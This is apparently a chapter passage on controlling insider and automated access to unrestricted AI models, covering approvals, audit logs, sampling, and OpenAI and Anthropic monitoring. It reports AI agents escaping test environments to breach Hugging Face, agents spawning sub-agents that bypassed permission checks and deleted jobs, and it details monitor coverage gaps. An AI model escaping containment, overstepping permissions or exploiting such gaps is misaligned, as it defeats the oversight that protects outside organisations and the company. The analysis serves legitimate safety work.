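A junior researcher whose manager asks for access has even more reason to keep quiet, because the manager decides on their promotion. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), by Heather Adkins and other Google engineers, suggests that people who feel unable to refuse a suspicious request should be able to refer it to a security team afterwards. Choosing an approver from another reporting line is safer, because the requester then has no say over the approver's pay or career. This works less well for a chief executive, who is at the top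 of every reporting line.

Friends are poor approvers too, even when they are honest. According to a 2014 NSA memo to Congress, a civilian employee typed his password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, without knowing what Snowden intended. Snowden captured the password and used it to reach material he couldn't otherwise open. Approving a close colleague's request without questions is much easier to excuse than handing over a password, so we should expect it to happen more often.

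A company can prevent requesters from picking a friend as their approver by assigning approvers at random. In Abbink's bribery game, changing partners every round reduced bribes for much the same reason. If one of twelve approvers is a wrongdoer's accomplice, a single request has an 8% chance of reaching the accomplice. But if the wrongdoer can withdraw and resubmit the request, five attempts raise the chance to 35%. The system should therefore send a resubmitted request to the same approver, and hide the approver's name until they have decided.

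Random assignment of approvers works only if everyone in the pool understands the request. A company with three virologists can't build a pool of twelve for virology trials. It could instead have a random member of the security team approve the access and one of the other virologists approve the questions. That virologist might still be the requester's friend, but the security team member would also have to approve.

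The company can measure whether its approvers are paying attention by sending them fake requests that they should reject. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of harmless bags. A fake request might ask for access to every subject when the stated task concerns only one, or for three months of access when the trial lasts three days. If approvers pass 40 out of 100, the company knows that they are missing about 40% of equally obvious requests, and probably more of those a clever insider would write.

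## Logging and reviewing use

A second approver can only judge what a user says she plans to do. To find out what she did, the company has to record her sessions and have someone else read the records. This review is easy to neglect. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, searched the bureau's case files for his own name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. The computer system could record such searches, but the FBI rarely looked at the records.

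### What the log should contain

A useful audit log lets a stranger reconstruct a session months later and compare it with the approval. For a biologist running a three-day virology trial, it would contain these entries:

| Entry | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The biologist, on her own account and laptop | Whether she had approval at the time |
| Stated purpose | The approved request for the trial | Whether her questions fit the trial |
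| Model version | The helpful-only variant of an older model | Whether she used the version she asked for |
| Restrictions removed | Biology classifier off, all others on | Whether the settings matched the approval |
| Full transcript | Every question and answer, with times | What she learned |
| Tools used | None | Whether the model could act outside the conversation |
| Exports | Scores only | What left the workspace |

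Ordinary computer logs often leave out the transcript. With only accounts and times, a reviewer could see that the biologist used the model for six hours on Tuesday, but not whether she asked about the trial's virus or a different one. The log needs to include the answers as well as the questions, because a vague question can get a detailed answer.

For automated jobs, the log should also record who started the program and who last changed its code. Otherwise the log will show only that the program's account used the model, and nobody will be accountable for the requests.

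The server that answers a request should log which restrictions were active, because the approval shows only what the company intended. The flag that turned off the filters for Anthropic's contractors also stopped the system from recording the filters' alerts, so a reviewer who relied on those alerts would have seen nothing wrong.

As a safeguard, the server can write each record before it returns the answer. If logging breaks, the model stops answering, and someone will report the problem within minutes. This would be too disruptive for a product with millions of customers, but a few dozen testers can wait an hour while an engineer fixes the log.

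### Protecting the log

Someone who misuses a model has a reason to delete the evidence. Write-once storage prevents this by blocking any change or deletion until a set date. US securities rules long required brokers to keep records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, until a 2022 amendment also allowed systems that record every change.

In September 2026, OpenAI recommended write-once storage for the transcripts of AI agents. The Indian Express reports that the aim was to make investigations reliable and prevent accidental edits. The recommendation was part of OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said the guidelines did not cover internal deployment, so a company could follow them completely and still let an administrator edit the biologist's transcripts.

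Write-once storage also doesn't prevent an administrator from switching off logging for an hour or sending the storage system a false record. The company can detect missing records by comparing the number of answers its servers produced with the number of records in the log.

To make later changes visible, it can link the records together. Each record *rᵢ* gets a fingerprint

*fᵢ = H(rᵢ, fᵢ₋₁)*

where *H* is a function that turns any text into a short string of characters, and *fᵢ₋₁* is the fingerprint of the record before it. If someone alters record 500, its fingerprint changes, and so do those of all the records after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company has to send the latest fingerprint every hour or so to a team that the administrator has no power over. This makes tampering evident, but it can't restore a lost record or show that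 a record was true when the server wrote it.

The people who run the log should not be users of the model, and users should not have permission to change the log's settings. Two people should have to approve any deletion from the log. A company can't forbid all deletions because some are legitimate, for example when an employee has pasted a colleague's medical details into a session.

### The NIST audit controls

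The AU controls in the NIST catalogue cover audit logs. AU-3 requires each record to show what kind of event occurred, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. AU-12 requires the system to generate these records for the events the organisation has chosen to log.

Neither control requires a transcript. AU-14, the control for session audits, covers recording the content of a user's session, and NIST tells organisations to involve lawyers when they design it. None of NIST's recommended sets of controls includes AU-14, so a company could adopt the set for high-risk systems without keeping any conversations.

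AU-5 requires the system to alert someone when logging fails, and an optional addition requires the system to shut down. AU-6 requires regular review of the logs for inappropriate or unusual activity. One of its additions has reviewers combine the logs with information from outside the computer system, such as personnel records. An AI company would need something similar to compare a transcript with the approved task.

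NIST's control AU-9 covers protecting the log from unauthorised reading, change and deletion. For high-risk systems, NIST recommends storing the records on a separate system and restricting who can administer them. Write-once storage and two-person approval for deletion are optional, but an AI company should use both, since the people it worries about may include its own administrators.

AU-11 covers how long to keep records but doesn't set a period. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic is moving towards keeping customer traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, because an attack can consist of many requests that each look harmless. Thirty days would be too short for staff records, since misconduct by staff can go unnoticed for longer. Google, for example, did not discover its employee Linwei Ding's uploads until about 19 months after he began.

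Two or three years seems a reasonable time to keep records of how staff use an unrestricted model. Storage isn't a reason to delete them sooner. If each session contains 100 kilobytes of text, 20,000 sessions take up about two gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

### When dangerous questions are the job

A monitor that checks only the content of requests will constantly flag authorised testers. If a customer asks how to make a virus spread more easily, the company can treat the question as a warning, block it and look at the account. A tester who asks the same question is probably doing her job.

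When Anthropic later checked its contractor traffic, a classifier flagged 1,197 exchanges as a high biological risk. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from other sources. About 95% of the flags concerned people who had a reason to ask.

The reviewer has to compare each session with the declared task. If the biologist's trial is about recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, questions about spraying it into a crowd fall outside the task, though they would be normal in a red-teaming exercise on attacks. Questions about buying equipment without attracting attention would be odd in either case, unless the approval mentions them. Timing and volume can also help. A session at 3 a.m. may only mean that the user has a deadline, but it needs an explanation if the user's trial finished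 the day before.

Even when the approval names a specific trial, a careful insider can choose one that covers what they want to know. Someone who wants to recover a particular virus could volunteer for the trial on that virus, and all their questions would fit the approved task. The log would still record what they had learned, which would help investigators later, but comparing it with the task would not reveal the misuse.

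### How many alarms are false

Suppose 40 authorised users run 20,000 sessions in a year, about two each per working day, and two of those sessions are misuse. A monitor flags 90% of misuse sessions and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. On average, it will produce 1.8 true alarms (2 × 0.9) and about 200 false ones (19,998 × 0.01), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

Suppose the monitor also reads the approved request, and this cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1%. False alarms fall to about 20, and true alarms stay at 1.8 if the extra check doesn't make the monitor miss any more misuse. It probably will miss more, because some insiders will pick a task that makes their misuse look legitimate. The last row of the table therefore assumes that detection falls to 50%.

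| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
| Content and purpose | 1.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Content and purpose, careful insiders | 1.0 | 20 | 4.8% |

Even 200 false alarms a year would take only 50 hours to read, at 15 minutes each. But reviewers, like approvers, grow careless when almost every case is innocent.

The example also assumes a high rate of misuse by staff. At the 0.1% per person per year assumed in earlier calculations, a group of 40 would have one wrongdoer about every 25 years. In most years every alarm would be false, and the reviewers would get no practice at recognising real misuse. The company can plant fake misuse sessions in the log and count how many the reviewers catch, just as it can send fake requests to approvers.

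### Random samples

A monitor may miss entire kinds of misuse that its designers did not anticipate. The company may find some of these by reading a random sample of sessions.

If reviewers read a random 5% of sessions, a person who misuses the model once has a 95% chance of escaping review. Someone who misuses it in 20 sessions has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of having at least one of them reviewed. Sampling is therefore better at catching repeated misuse than a single theft of information. A novice who needed months of help with a biological weapon would leave many more sessions to find than an expert who needed to ask only one question.

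Reviewing a 5% sample of 20,000 sessions means reading 1,000 sessions. At 15 minutes each, that takes 250 hours, five times as long as reading the 200 false alarms. If the monitor already catches 90% of misuse sessions, adding the sample raises the chance of finding any particular one to only 90.5%. The sample is mainly useful for checking whether the monitor really catches 90%.

The company can make better use of the same review hours by sampling riskier sessions more heavily. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 sessions involve exports or a model with every classifier off. Reviewers could read 500 of those (25%) and 500 of the other 18,000 (about 3%). They should also read at least one session from every user each year, and users shouldn't be able to predict which sessions reviewers will choose.

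Reviewers also need to see several sessions from the same person together. A user could ask for one step of a dangerous procedure each week, and no single session would look suspicious. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or key against that customer, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

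OpenAI has described a large system for reviewing internal use, though it mainly monitors the models' conduct. In March 2026 the company was checking its coding agents' sessions after they ended. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that another model read the agents' reasoning and tool use, looked for behaviour that seemed to conflict with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

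In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools.

By the end of October, OpenAI had a four-layer monitoring system, according to NDTV Profit. In the first layer, small classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. They produce many false alarms by design, and OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the second layer, in case they have missed something. The second layer is a model that reads an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, goes straight to this layer, which checks it at the end of each turn.

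If the reviewing model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads more of the history. It can check what an evaluation was for and run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a final layer compares the transcript with network logs and earlier incidents, then decides whether to alert a person.

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitoring covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and most work with somewhat weaker models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools.

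High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes of the first alert, according to NDTV Profit. In September, when a model in training found a way onto the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The September case is better evidence because OpenAI had already studied the Hugging Face incident when it ran the replay.

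In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. That is a lot for reinforcement learning runs, but it would be trivial for a few dozen people typing questions into a helpful-only model.

None of this shows whether OpenAI would catch an employee who misused such a model. Business Today describes the aim as detecting when a model's behaviour drifts from what its developers intended, but a helpful-only model is behaving as intended when it gives a biologist an excellent protocol for a dangerous virus. The biologist might also get the protocol without using tools, and in its November statement OpenAI promised full coverage only for deployments that use tools.

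OpenAI could fairly easily adapt the system to check whether a user's questions fit their approved request, since the investigating agent can already check the purpose of an evaluation. The company may already do this without saying so, because publishing the details would help an insider avoid detection.

### Anthropic's coverage

Anthropic gave figures for the monitoring of Claude Code in February 2026. A model reviewed at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, and flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second model removed common false alarms, a tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

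Software therefore resolves almost all the flags. Anthropic tested the first stage on 187 artificial attacks, and it caught 91% of them. The company had not tested the second model in the same way. If that model wrongly discarded half of the attacks it received, only about 45% of all attacks would remain flagged, but the published 91% would not change because it covers only the first stage.

By August, people were reading about 50 cases a week. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the share of each kind of internal traffic that the monitors checked. The last column below shows the chance that the monitors check at least one of 20 suspicious items, assuming they pick items independently.

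| Internal traffic | Share checked | Chance of checking at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning from common agent software | 100% | 100% |
| Tool calls with real effects from common coding agents | 25% | 99.7% |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and tool use | 5% | 64% |
| Other traffic with tool use | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.4% |

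The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened in traffic that it checked at a rate of 0.2%. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, so some of its checking rates have probably risen.

An employee who types questions into a helpful-only model, without an agent or tools, would seem to fall into the last row, unless Anthropic monitors these models separately. The monitors also look for misbehavior by the model, while other systems screen for misuse such as weapons development. In February, Anthropic said those other systems were "deployed heavily but not universally on internal traffic". Its security monitoring for malicious insiders covers actions on its servers and computers, so it may catch someone copying files, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it would detect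 a dangerous conversation.

A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic also acknowledges that the monitoring can be disabled in simple ways, and it describes these methods only in the unredacted report. Leaving them out of the public version is sensible, but the technical staff who can read the full version include people the monitoring is supposed to cover.

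### The case for logging all internal use

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that companies should log all internal use of their frontier models, even if they fully trust their staff, because the models themselves may not be trustworthy. Companies use unreleased models to write security code and analyse safety tests, and a model could exploit that work to escape the company's control.

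Adler compares the internal use of AI models to handling new pathogens in a laboratory. A car company can test a faulty prototype on its own grounds without endangering the public, but a pathogen can leak. He wants companies, at a minimum, to keep logs, analyse them afterwards and follow up on anything worrying. He expects that they will soon also need systems that can step in while a model is working.

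When Adler wrote, he thought much internal use went unmonitored. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun monitoring much more of it, but an incident at Anthropic supports his argument. An employee whose use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletion from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record.

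Adler's argument is about models, but the same transcript also shows what the employee asked for. Logging everyone also avoids singling anyone out. If a company logs only the people it suspects, logging someone amounts to an accusation, and managers will hesitate to do it to a friend or a star researcher.

Logging all internal use is much more intrusive than logging only the use of unrestricted ("helpful-only") models, because staff use ordinary Claude or ChatGPT for thousands of harmless things. A company can keep every record and still have people read very few of them. For ordinary models, software could screen the logs and people could read only what it flags. For helpful-only models, it is reasonable for people to read a random sample as well.

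### Privacy and chilled research

An employee might ask an internal model about a medical problem, a dispute with a manager, or how to organise a union. If the company keeps the transcript, someone may read it later for a reason unrelated to safety.

European law limits how employers can monitor their staff. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer, lost his job after his employer read personal messages he had sent from a work account. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because its courts had not established whether the employer had told him beforehand how extensive the monitoring would be. New York State requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

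Monitoring also has to protect other people's privacy. Anthropic let a fairly small minority of employees opt out of its Claude Code monitoring, for example because they worked with users' data that the monitor couldn't yet protect properly. This limitation is a good reason to build a better monitor. Until then, each exemption leaves some employees' use unmonitored.

A company can partly protect staff privacy when it logs use of an unrestricted model by confining the model to a separate workspace and telling people to use it only for the approved task. Few people will discuss personal matters there. The company should also promise in writing that managers can't use the logs to judge performance, and keep that promise, or staff will move their work to systems that aren't logged.

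Monitoring can also discourage honest work. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell significantly after June 2013, when the public learned of the NSA's surveillance. The study can't show why each reader stayed away, but some probably feared how reading about a lawful subject would look.

A safety researcher whose use is logged may hesitate to follow a hunch that falls slightly outside the approved task. Many useful discoveries about models begin with an odd question, so a company that treats every departure from the plan as suspicious will get duller research. It can reduce this problem by letting users add a sentence of explanation when they change direction. Reviewers should ask the researcher about a departure first, unless there is evidence of serious wrongdoing and alerting the researcher might lead to more harm.

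Research that embarrasses the company needs more protection. If a researcher is testing whether the chief executive's claims about a model are true, the chief executive shouldn't be able to read the transcripts.

### Logs that are dangerous to read

A log of an unrestricted model's answers contains the material the company is trying to keep from the public. The records of a virology trial contain each biologist's 16 hours of questions and the model's best attempts to answer them. Someone who stole the log could read the experts' questions, so they wouldn't need to know what to ask, as they would with a stolen account.

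The company can reduce the danger by encrypting the transcripts and storing them apart from the other log entries. A reviewer can then check names, dates, settings and exports without opening a transcript. A reviewer who needs to read transcripts would open them in a locked workspace, one session at a time, and the system would also record each time a transcript is opened.

A model could also summarise each session and leave out the hazardous details, so that most reviewers never see a working protocol. But a summary may omit a single out-of-place question, so someone still has to read some of the full transcripts.

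Anyone who can read the full logs has second-hand access to dangerous capabilities, so the company should vet them and count them towards its limit on users. Five full-time reviewers for 40 users would enlarge the group by an eighth. The company could enlarge it by less if two reviewers could read everything and several others saw only the entries without dangerous content.

### Who should read the logs

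Other virologists are best able to understand a virologist's questions, but they may be friends with the user or hope to work with them. They may also share the user's views about the company. A reviewer who believes a rushed launch is vital to the company's mission could excuse a colleague who broke the rules to meet the deadline.

At Anthropic, the people who read the flagged transcripts are researchers in AI control, the field that studies how to keep untrustworthy models from doing harm. They are a sensible choice for judging whether a model misbehaved, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a fellow researcher did, because they belong to the same small professional community.

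One solution is to divide the review. A security reviewer from outside the research teams compares each session with its approval and checks the times, settings and exports. If the subject needs an expert, a specialist from another team reads the transcript without the user's name. This protects against favouritism and prejudice about where users come from, though if the company has only a few experts in the subject, the specialist will often guess who the user is.

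Reviewers can also dismiss a correct warning because they are busy. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that people had rejected some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. Reviewers of staff sessions could easily make the same mistake. They should have to record why they dismissed a warning, and a second person should check some of the dismissals.

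Reviewers, like approvers, should be outside the reporting line of the people they check. OpenAI says a board committee oversees its decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Such a committee could also receive reports on staff misuse. A company would do better to have outside auditors read the log of the chief executive's sessions.

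## Contractors who were given access by mistake

Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people could use Anthropic's models without the blocking classifiers for biological weapons, and Anthropic didn't know. They worked through its human feedback platforms, where people talk to a model and rate its answers so that the company can use the ratings in training. Anthropic disclosed this in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, along with a second incident in which a few contractors deliberately accessed models that weren't part of their work.

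### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the human feedback platforms until April 2026. In that time, people on the platforms produced about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate fixed answers, so someone curious about a pathogen could ask follow-up questions.

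The accidental exemption was five times as large as the largest one Anthropic is known to have granted on purpose, which covered up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company. Nobody had reviewed the accidental exemption, and the models' refusal training was the only remaining safeguard against harmful requests.

A contractor could have found the gap by accident, by asking a question the model would normally refuse and getting an answer. An outsider could hardly have planned an attack around it, because Anthropic hadn't noticed it either.

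### How one flag disabled two safeguards

Contractors got access by mistake because a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use also applied to them on the feedback platforms. This may have happened because Anthropic's own teams used the same infrastructure.

The flag switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic. If it had switched off only the blocking, reviewers would still have received alerts and could have asked why the system was answering the requests that triggered them. With both off, reviewers received no alerts from the platforms, just as they would have if no contractor had misused the models.

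The lack of alerts should have been suspicious, because some contractors' job was to ask dangerous questions. Anthropic's later review found 440 high-risk transcripts from people outside its own teams, or about nine a week. If the live classifiers had flagged anything like that number, even two weeks without an alert would have been unusual. A company can use separate settings for blocking and recording, and investigate when a busy platform produces no alerts.

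Anthropic would probably also have found the gap on the first day if it had used a contractor's account to send one of the test prompts it runs on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

### The retrospective review

The system had not recorded the alerts, but the platforms had kept transcripts, so Anthropic could review the past exchanges. One person would need about 1,100 working years to read all 133 million at one minute each, so Anthropic instructed a model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content.

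Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic sorted these by source, and staff then read some of them.

| Source | Transcripts rated high risk | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

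### What the review could have missed

The review is good evidence about the 62 transcripts, because people read all of them, but weaker evidence about the millions of exchanges that Sonnet 5 did not flag. The Next Web gives no figure for how often Sonnet 5 misses harmful conversations, and doesn't mention anyone reading a sample of the unflagged ones. If the model misses one in ten, a single case of misuse had a 10% chance of going undetected, and a higher chance if the contractor worded questions innocently. If Sonnet 5 read only what people wrote, it could also have missed a harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous answer.

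Planted cases would let Anthropic estimate the miss rate, but would say little about kinds of misuse that the testers hadn't thought of.

Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, which is a more avoidable weakness. Red-teaming could hide an attempt to get help with a biological weapon, because dangerous questions are part of the work. A random sample of 30 would have had a 92% chance of missing a single transcript of real misuse, and about a 43% chance of missing all of them if there had been ten. At 15 minutes each, one person could have read all 378 in about 95 hours.

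Reading these transcripts would not have settled every case, but staff could have compared each conversation with its assigned exercise. The same applies to the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, which make up 63% of the total. Most of those were probably legitimate testing, but they would also include any conversations in which an employee misused the platform.

Anthropic's point about short conversations depends on its view that an attacker would need sustained help over weeks. thezvi thinks one conversation could help substantially, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few steps. A novice would need the sustained help Anthropic describes, but a trained biologist might be missing only a single technique. Short conversations can also add up, since the average person on the platforms had thousands of exchanges.

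Anthropic is probably right that no serious harm resulted. Very few people want to build a biological weapon, those who do would still have to do the laboratory work, and hardly anyone could have known that the classifiers were off. The review is weaker evidence than these reasons because, although it could detect obvious misuse, it could easily miss one careful person.

### The API key and the outside tip

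In the second incident, contractors for data-labelling vendors, companies that supply people to write and rate examples for AI training, knowingly accessed models outside their assignments. They did this by exploiting a flaw in one of the platforms to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model.

One of those models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release. The access path stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them the contractors could use it to reach Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers that block requests. The gap on the feedback platforms probably made this incident worse. A working classifier would have blocked most requests for help with a biological weapon, though it would not have stopped the contractors from using the key.

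Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026, after the contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. It contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip and closed the access path the same day. Because Anthropic's own monitoring did not flag the access first, others besides the few people it identified may have done something similar.

The contractors did not reach model weights, customer data or the company's core networks. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that they went through the vendors' environment, not the interface Anthropic's customers use. Keeping these systems apart limited the damage.

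A contractor hired to rate one model's answers should have a key that works only for that model. If the key had been limited this way, the same flaw would have given the contractors little access they didn't already have. An alert for any request to an unassigned model could have reached Anthropic in minutes.

thezvi also thinks the contractors are unlikely to have used Mythos Preview for biological weapons, and notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs. He would worry far more about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. A program with a working key could collect thousands of answers in two weeks. The people doing this wouldn't need any interest in weapons, since a copy of an unreleased model's abilities has commercial value.

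thezvi draws a broader lesson about classifiers. If someone claimed to have beaten them, he would think it quite likely that they had gone around the classifiers instead of finding a jailbreak that worked against them. Both incidents fit this. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, but a classifier that resists every jailbreak still does nothing for traffic that never passes through it.

### Vetting by the vendors

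Anthropic left it to the vendors to vet these contractors. In August it acknowledged that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the threat from known chemical and biological weapons, and the threat actors are individuals or small groups with limited resources. They are the least capable attackers in Anthropic's plans, so they should be the easiest to screen out.

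In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed. The vendors' red-teamers, who could most easily ask dangerous questions without raising suspicion, had therefore passed checks that Anthropic considered inadequate.

Vendors have little reason to vet more strictly than their customers demand. They may need to find thousands of people quickly for a project that lasts a few weeks, and they can lose the contract if their checks are slow. If the work is remote, a vendor may never meet the people it hires. Someone it turns down can also apply to another vendor, and the AI company won't learn of the first refusal unless the vendors share information.

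An AI company could require minimum background checks in its vendor contracts and audit whether vendors carry them out. A $50 identity and criminal record check for each of 50,000 people would cost $2.5 million, which a company of Anthropic's size can afford. But it would mostly catch people with false identities or criminal records, and an attacker with neither would pass.

It would be better to rely less on vendors' vetting. Someone who rates cooking advice or computer code doesn't need a model without biological classifiers. If the company keeps the classifiers on for all contractors by default, it can itself vet the few who do biological red-teaming, as strictly as it vets its own staff. It would then rely on vendors mainly to supply competent people.

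### The corrected February rating

When Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, the classifiers had been off on the feedback platforms for about nine months, and tens of thousands of people who had not been manually vetted were using its models without them. The report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and listed real-time classifiers and the manual vetting of exempt users among the protections behind that rating.

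In August, Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic had assessed the channels it thought of as ways to reach a model, but these did not include the feedback platforms, which contractors used every day. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered a different part of the February report, so it did not check the weapons rating.

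Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as low instead of very low. It had found no harm, but the safeguards were weaker than it had believed, and discovering this made it think there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi agrees that unknown issues are the right thing to worry about, and is troubled that such mistakes last so long and affect so many people.

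thezvi doesn't think "very low" and "low" have strict definitions, so a reader can't tell whether the correction means the estimated risk has doubled or risen tenfold. The correction is more useful as a warning about how companies make these ratings. A company lists its safeguards and judges what could still get past them. If it is wrong about where a safeguard operates, careful reasoning from that list won't reveal the mistake.

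### What changed, and whether others have checked

The contractors' access without classifiers ended in April 2026, the same month Anthropic closed the path to the API key. Anthropic's August report covers the feedback platforms as a possible route to misuse. It is less clear what the company has changed about vendor vetting. The footnote about threat actors getting hired applies to the period before April. That could mean that vendors now screen people better, or only that a malicious contractor would now face working classifiers. The Next Web doesn't describe any new requirements for vendors.

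Anthropic also has a longer-term plan, quoted by thezvi, to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. It intends to finish this before its models can greatly speed up AI research, and has reported some progress. The system could catch another gap like the one on the feedback platforms only if Anthropic counts contractors' work as critical development.

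Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The monitoring gaps that OpenAI acknowledged that month concerned AI agents and don't show whether its contractors' traffic passes through its filters.

Other companies may have checked and found nothing, or found something and kept it private. They also rely on outside vendors. In June 2025 *Business Insider* reported that Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, had left confidential documents about its work for Google, Meta and xAI open to anyone with the link. The leak did not involve model access, but it suggests that Anthropic is not the only AI company whose vendors have weak security. A developer could run the basic check in an afternoon by using an ordinary contractor's account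 to send a prompt that its classifiers should block, then seeing whether the model answers and whether the system records an alert.

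## Test runs and outside testers

The contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms typed their own messages, but in an automated test, an engineer starts a program that sends thousands of requests to an unrestricted model. She may not look at the results until the next morning. If the model is working as an agent, it also chooses what to do at each step.

In 2026, automated hacking tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute led to models attacking real organisations. All three ran such tests routinely. Nothing suggests that the staff who started them meant any harm, so stricter vetting would have made no difference.

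### Why approving the engineer isn't enough

By vetting an engineer, a company can assess whether she might misuse a model, but it learns little about what an agent will do after she starts it. She can also start a great many agents. ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI was running in July, has 898 tasks. If a separate agent works on each task and takes 200 steps, the run contains about 180,000 actions. One person would need about 500 hours to read them all at ten seconds each.

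Reading the log afterwards may also be too late, because an agent with internet access can act on its own dangerous answer immediately, while a person who gets one from a model needs time to use it.

Automated tests can also hide a dishonest employee's misuse of the model. She could add one question about a virus to a test of 1,000 questions and collect the answer with the rest. Software can easily catch this by comparing every request with a list of questions the company has approved. It can't check an agent's later steps this way, because nobody knows in advance what they will be.

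### What approval of a run should name

Since nobody can approve every step, the company has to approve the run as a whole. For a two-day hacking test, the approval might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | One named engineer, with a deputy at night |
| Purpose | Measure how many of 100 flawed programs the model can break into |
| Model version | One exact snapshot |
| Restrictions removed | Cyber classifier off, everything else on |
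| Network access | None, and someone has tested this |
| Duration | 48 hours, then the run ends automatically |
| Live supervision | A monitor that can block actions, and a person on call |
| Who can stop it | Anyone on call, without asking the owner |

The engineer needs a new approval to change any of these. Otherwise she could get permission to test an old model without internet access, then swap in a newer one and connect it to the internet.

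The approval should list each restriction separately because a test may not require removing all of them. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its blocking classifiers to measure what the models could do. But the models also lacked the standing instructions that customers' versions receive and the program that reviews risky actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that models were more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

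A company can measure how well a model hacks inside a test environment while instructing it not to leave. The company would have to check that the instruction doesn't lower the score, which it could do by running some of the tasks with and without it. It shouldn't rely on the instruction alone, since Anthropic found that a helpful-only model largely ignored instructions to refuse.

Whoever approves the purpose should also ask whether the tasks are possible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other while attacking Hugging Face. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they stayed stuck longer.

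A company can confirm that each task has a solution, limit how long an agent may work on it, and let the agent report that it is stuck, rather than remove every unsolved task. Removing them all would make the test much less useful, because a new model might be the first to solve one.

### A warning that didn't stop the run

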